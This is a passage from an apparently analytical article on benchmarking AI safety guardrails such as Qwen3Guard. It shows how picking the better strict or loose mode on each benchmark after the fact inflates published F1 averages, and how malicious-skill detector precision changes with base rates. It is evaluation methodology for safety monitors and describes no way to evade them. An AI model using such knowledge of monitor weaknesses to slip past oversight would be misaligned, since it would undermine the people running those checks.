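| RTP-LX, English | 92.1% / 74.8% | 85–100% | 60–70% | 85–100% | 80–100% |
| RTP-LX, Arabic | 88.4% / 43.5% | 79–100% | 28–35% | 79–100% | 57–100% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5% / 97.4% | 99% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The last row has exact values because SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts. There can't be any false positives, so the F1 determines the recall.

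Loose mode scores higher on ToxicChat and OpenAI's set because it raises fewer false alarms. In strict mode, between a third and almost half of the ToxicChat prompts that Qwen3Guard flags are labelled harmless. Strict mode scores higher on Aegis and RTP-LX because loose mode misses too many harmful cases. On the Arabic prompts in RTP-LX, loose mode misses about two thirds of the cases labelled harmful, while strict mode misses at most 21%.

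Qwen attributes this to differences in the datasets' policies. Some policies let borderline prompts through and leave the model to answer them safely, while others call for stopping anything risky before it reaches the model. This would explain why the mode matters less for replies, where there is no later step to rely on. On six of the seven English reply benchmarks, the two modes score within two points of each other.

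*FlexGuard* (2026) supports this explanation with a benchmark that has strict, moderate and loose versions of its safety policy. Qwen3Guard did best at classifying prompts under the strict policy, but its F1 fell by 19.2% under the loose one. For replies, the fall was 14.8%.

### Picking the better mode afterwards

Qwen's headline average of 90.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model on English prompts uses the higher-scoring mode on each benchmark. Averaging each mode separately gives different results.

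| Average F1 | English prompts | English replies | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mode throughout | 86.2% | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Loose mode throughout | 86.3% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| Better mode on each benchmark (published) | 90.0% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Best competitor in Qwen's comparison | 87.0% | 79.9% | 68.4% |

On English prompts, Qwen3Guard leads only if its mode can change between benchmarks. In either fixed mode, it scores slightly below PolyGuard, a guardrail with only two labels. Its leads on English replies and Chinese prompts don't depend on switching modes.

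For guardrails with two modes, the published average uses the higher of the two scores on each benchmark. An operator can't count on achieving that average, because they must choose one mode in advance. The method also favours these guardrails over PolyGuard, which has only one score per benchmark. Taking the higher score can't lower a guardrail's average, and can raise it even when the two scores differ only by chance.

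Qwen also tested a version of its 4-billion-parameter model trained without the "Controversial" label. Its average F1 on the seven English prompt benchmarks works out at 85.8%. With the label, the average is 85.6% in strict mode, 85.1% in loose mode and 89.4% using the better mode for each benchmark. The average therefore improves only when the mode is chosen to suit each benchmark.

The label still helped on ToxicChat, where loose mode scored 80.9%, compared with 71.1% for the version without it. An operator whose policy resembles ToxicChat's would benefit, provided they recognised the resemblance beforehand. They could check by testing both modes on a few hundred of their own labelled cases.

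Other evaluators have made the choice before the final test. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers text and images, lists Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes as separate entries. When a benchmark has official validation data, *SafeAtlas-VL* uses only that data to set the cut-off for its own numerical risk scores, then keeps the cut-off fixed for the test. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, compares several guardrails with human labels and then uses Qwen3Guard in strict mode for its main analyses. In the comparison with human labels, Qwen3Guard caught 89.0% of unsafe replies.

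*Exstill* (2026) also follows Qwen's method, which it cites, and reports each guardrail's F1 in "best mode". Its own guardrail scores within one point of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version, and both can benefit from the choice of mode. Llama Guard 4 can't, because it answers only "safe" or "unsafe". It scores 13 to 15 points lower in English. The choice of mode probably doesn't explain a gap that large, since it added less than four points to the English averages in Qwen's tables.

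### Rankings that depend on the mode

In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both Qwen3Guard modes independently while evaluating a new guardrail. They measured how well each model classified requests and replies and how well it recognised refusals. The mode does not affect Qwen3Guard's refusal score.

| F1 | Requests | Replies | Refusals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 76.5% | 81.3% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
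| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 83.7% | 79.1% | 90.7% | 84.5% |
| RealGuard 8B | 82.8% | 81.6% | 90.3% | 84.9% |

Loose mode is seven points better on requests in Liu and colleagues' results, although the two modes were almost tied in Qwen's. Liu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of cases, while Qwen's average gives every benchmark equal weight. The difference suggests that many of the cases come from datasets that favour loose mode, such as ToxicChat. Which mode looks better can therefore depend on how the evaluator averages the benchmarks, even when the guardrail's verdicts are the same.

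RealGuard has the highest mean in the table. But if Qwen3Guard used loose mode for requests and strict mode for replies, its mean would be (83.7 + 81.3 + 90.7) / 3 = 85.2%, slightly ahead of RealGuard. An operator could use this combination, because it is always clear whether the text being checked is a request or a reply. It is more reasonable than switching modes for each benchmark, although someone would still need to confirm it on new data.

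The same thing happens in a vendor's comparison. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) lists the two modes separately for six English prompt benchmarks. Qwen3Guard's largest model averages 83.9% in strict mode and 84.3% in loose mode, while the vendor's own product averages 87.1%. With the better mode on each benchmark, Qwen3Guard would average 88.3% and rank above the vendor's product.

All three papers report the modes in a way that puts the developers' own guardrail first. Listing fixed modes separately is still fairer, because each row describes a setting that somebody could use.

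Copied results need checking too. Wang and Li report that Qwen3Guard's largest model scores 88.1% on Arabic prompts in loose mode, but Qwen's own table gives 43.5%. The discrepancy is probably a copying error, because Wang and Li's strict-mode row for the 4-billion-parameter model is also almost identical to Qwen's row for the larger one. Someone reading only the copied table would conclude that the mode makes no difference on Arabic prompts, where it matters most.

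### What a reader can recompute

How much a reader can reconstruct depends on what the evaluator merged before publishing.

| Published results | What a reader can calculate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of blocked and unblocked cases | Any two-verdict score, for any mix of cases | How many unblocked cases got a warning |
| The same counts and the causes of misses | How many harmful cases had a relevant finding but no block | How many harmless cases got a warning |
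| F1 with warnings counted both ways | Ranges for precision and recall | Usually, the exact shares of cases that got a warning |
| Detection and false positive rates with warnings counted both ways | The share of each group that got a warning | How many users heed the warnings |
| Only the better of two F1 scores | An upper limit for both modes | The score in the other mode |

Even when counts don't include warnings, readers can use them to recalculate precision for any of the six detectors at a different share of malicious skills. With the language model Qwen3.6, skill-vetter blocked 822 of 884 malicious skills and 37 of 589 benign ones, so its precision was 95.7%. If only 157 in every 98,380 skills were malicious, as in the earlier survey, the same block rates would give a precision of about 2%.

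No such correction can recover ClawHub's "suspicious" verdicts. Without them, a reader can't work out the engine's prevention rate, even with a measured heed rate. But the researchers saved the engine's full reports, and the engine scans a skill in only about 0.05 seconds. Rerunning it on all 1,477 skills and keeping the three verdicts separate would take little more than a minute.
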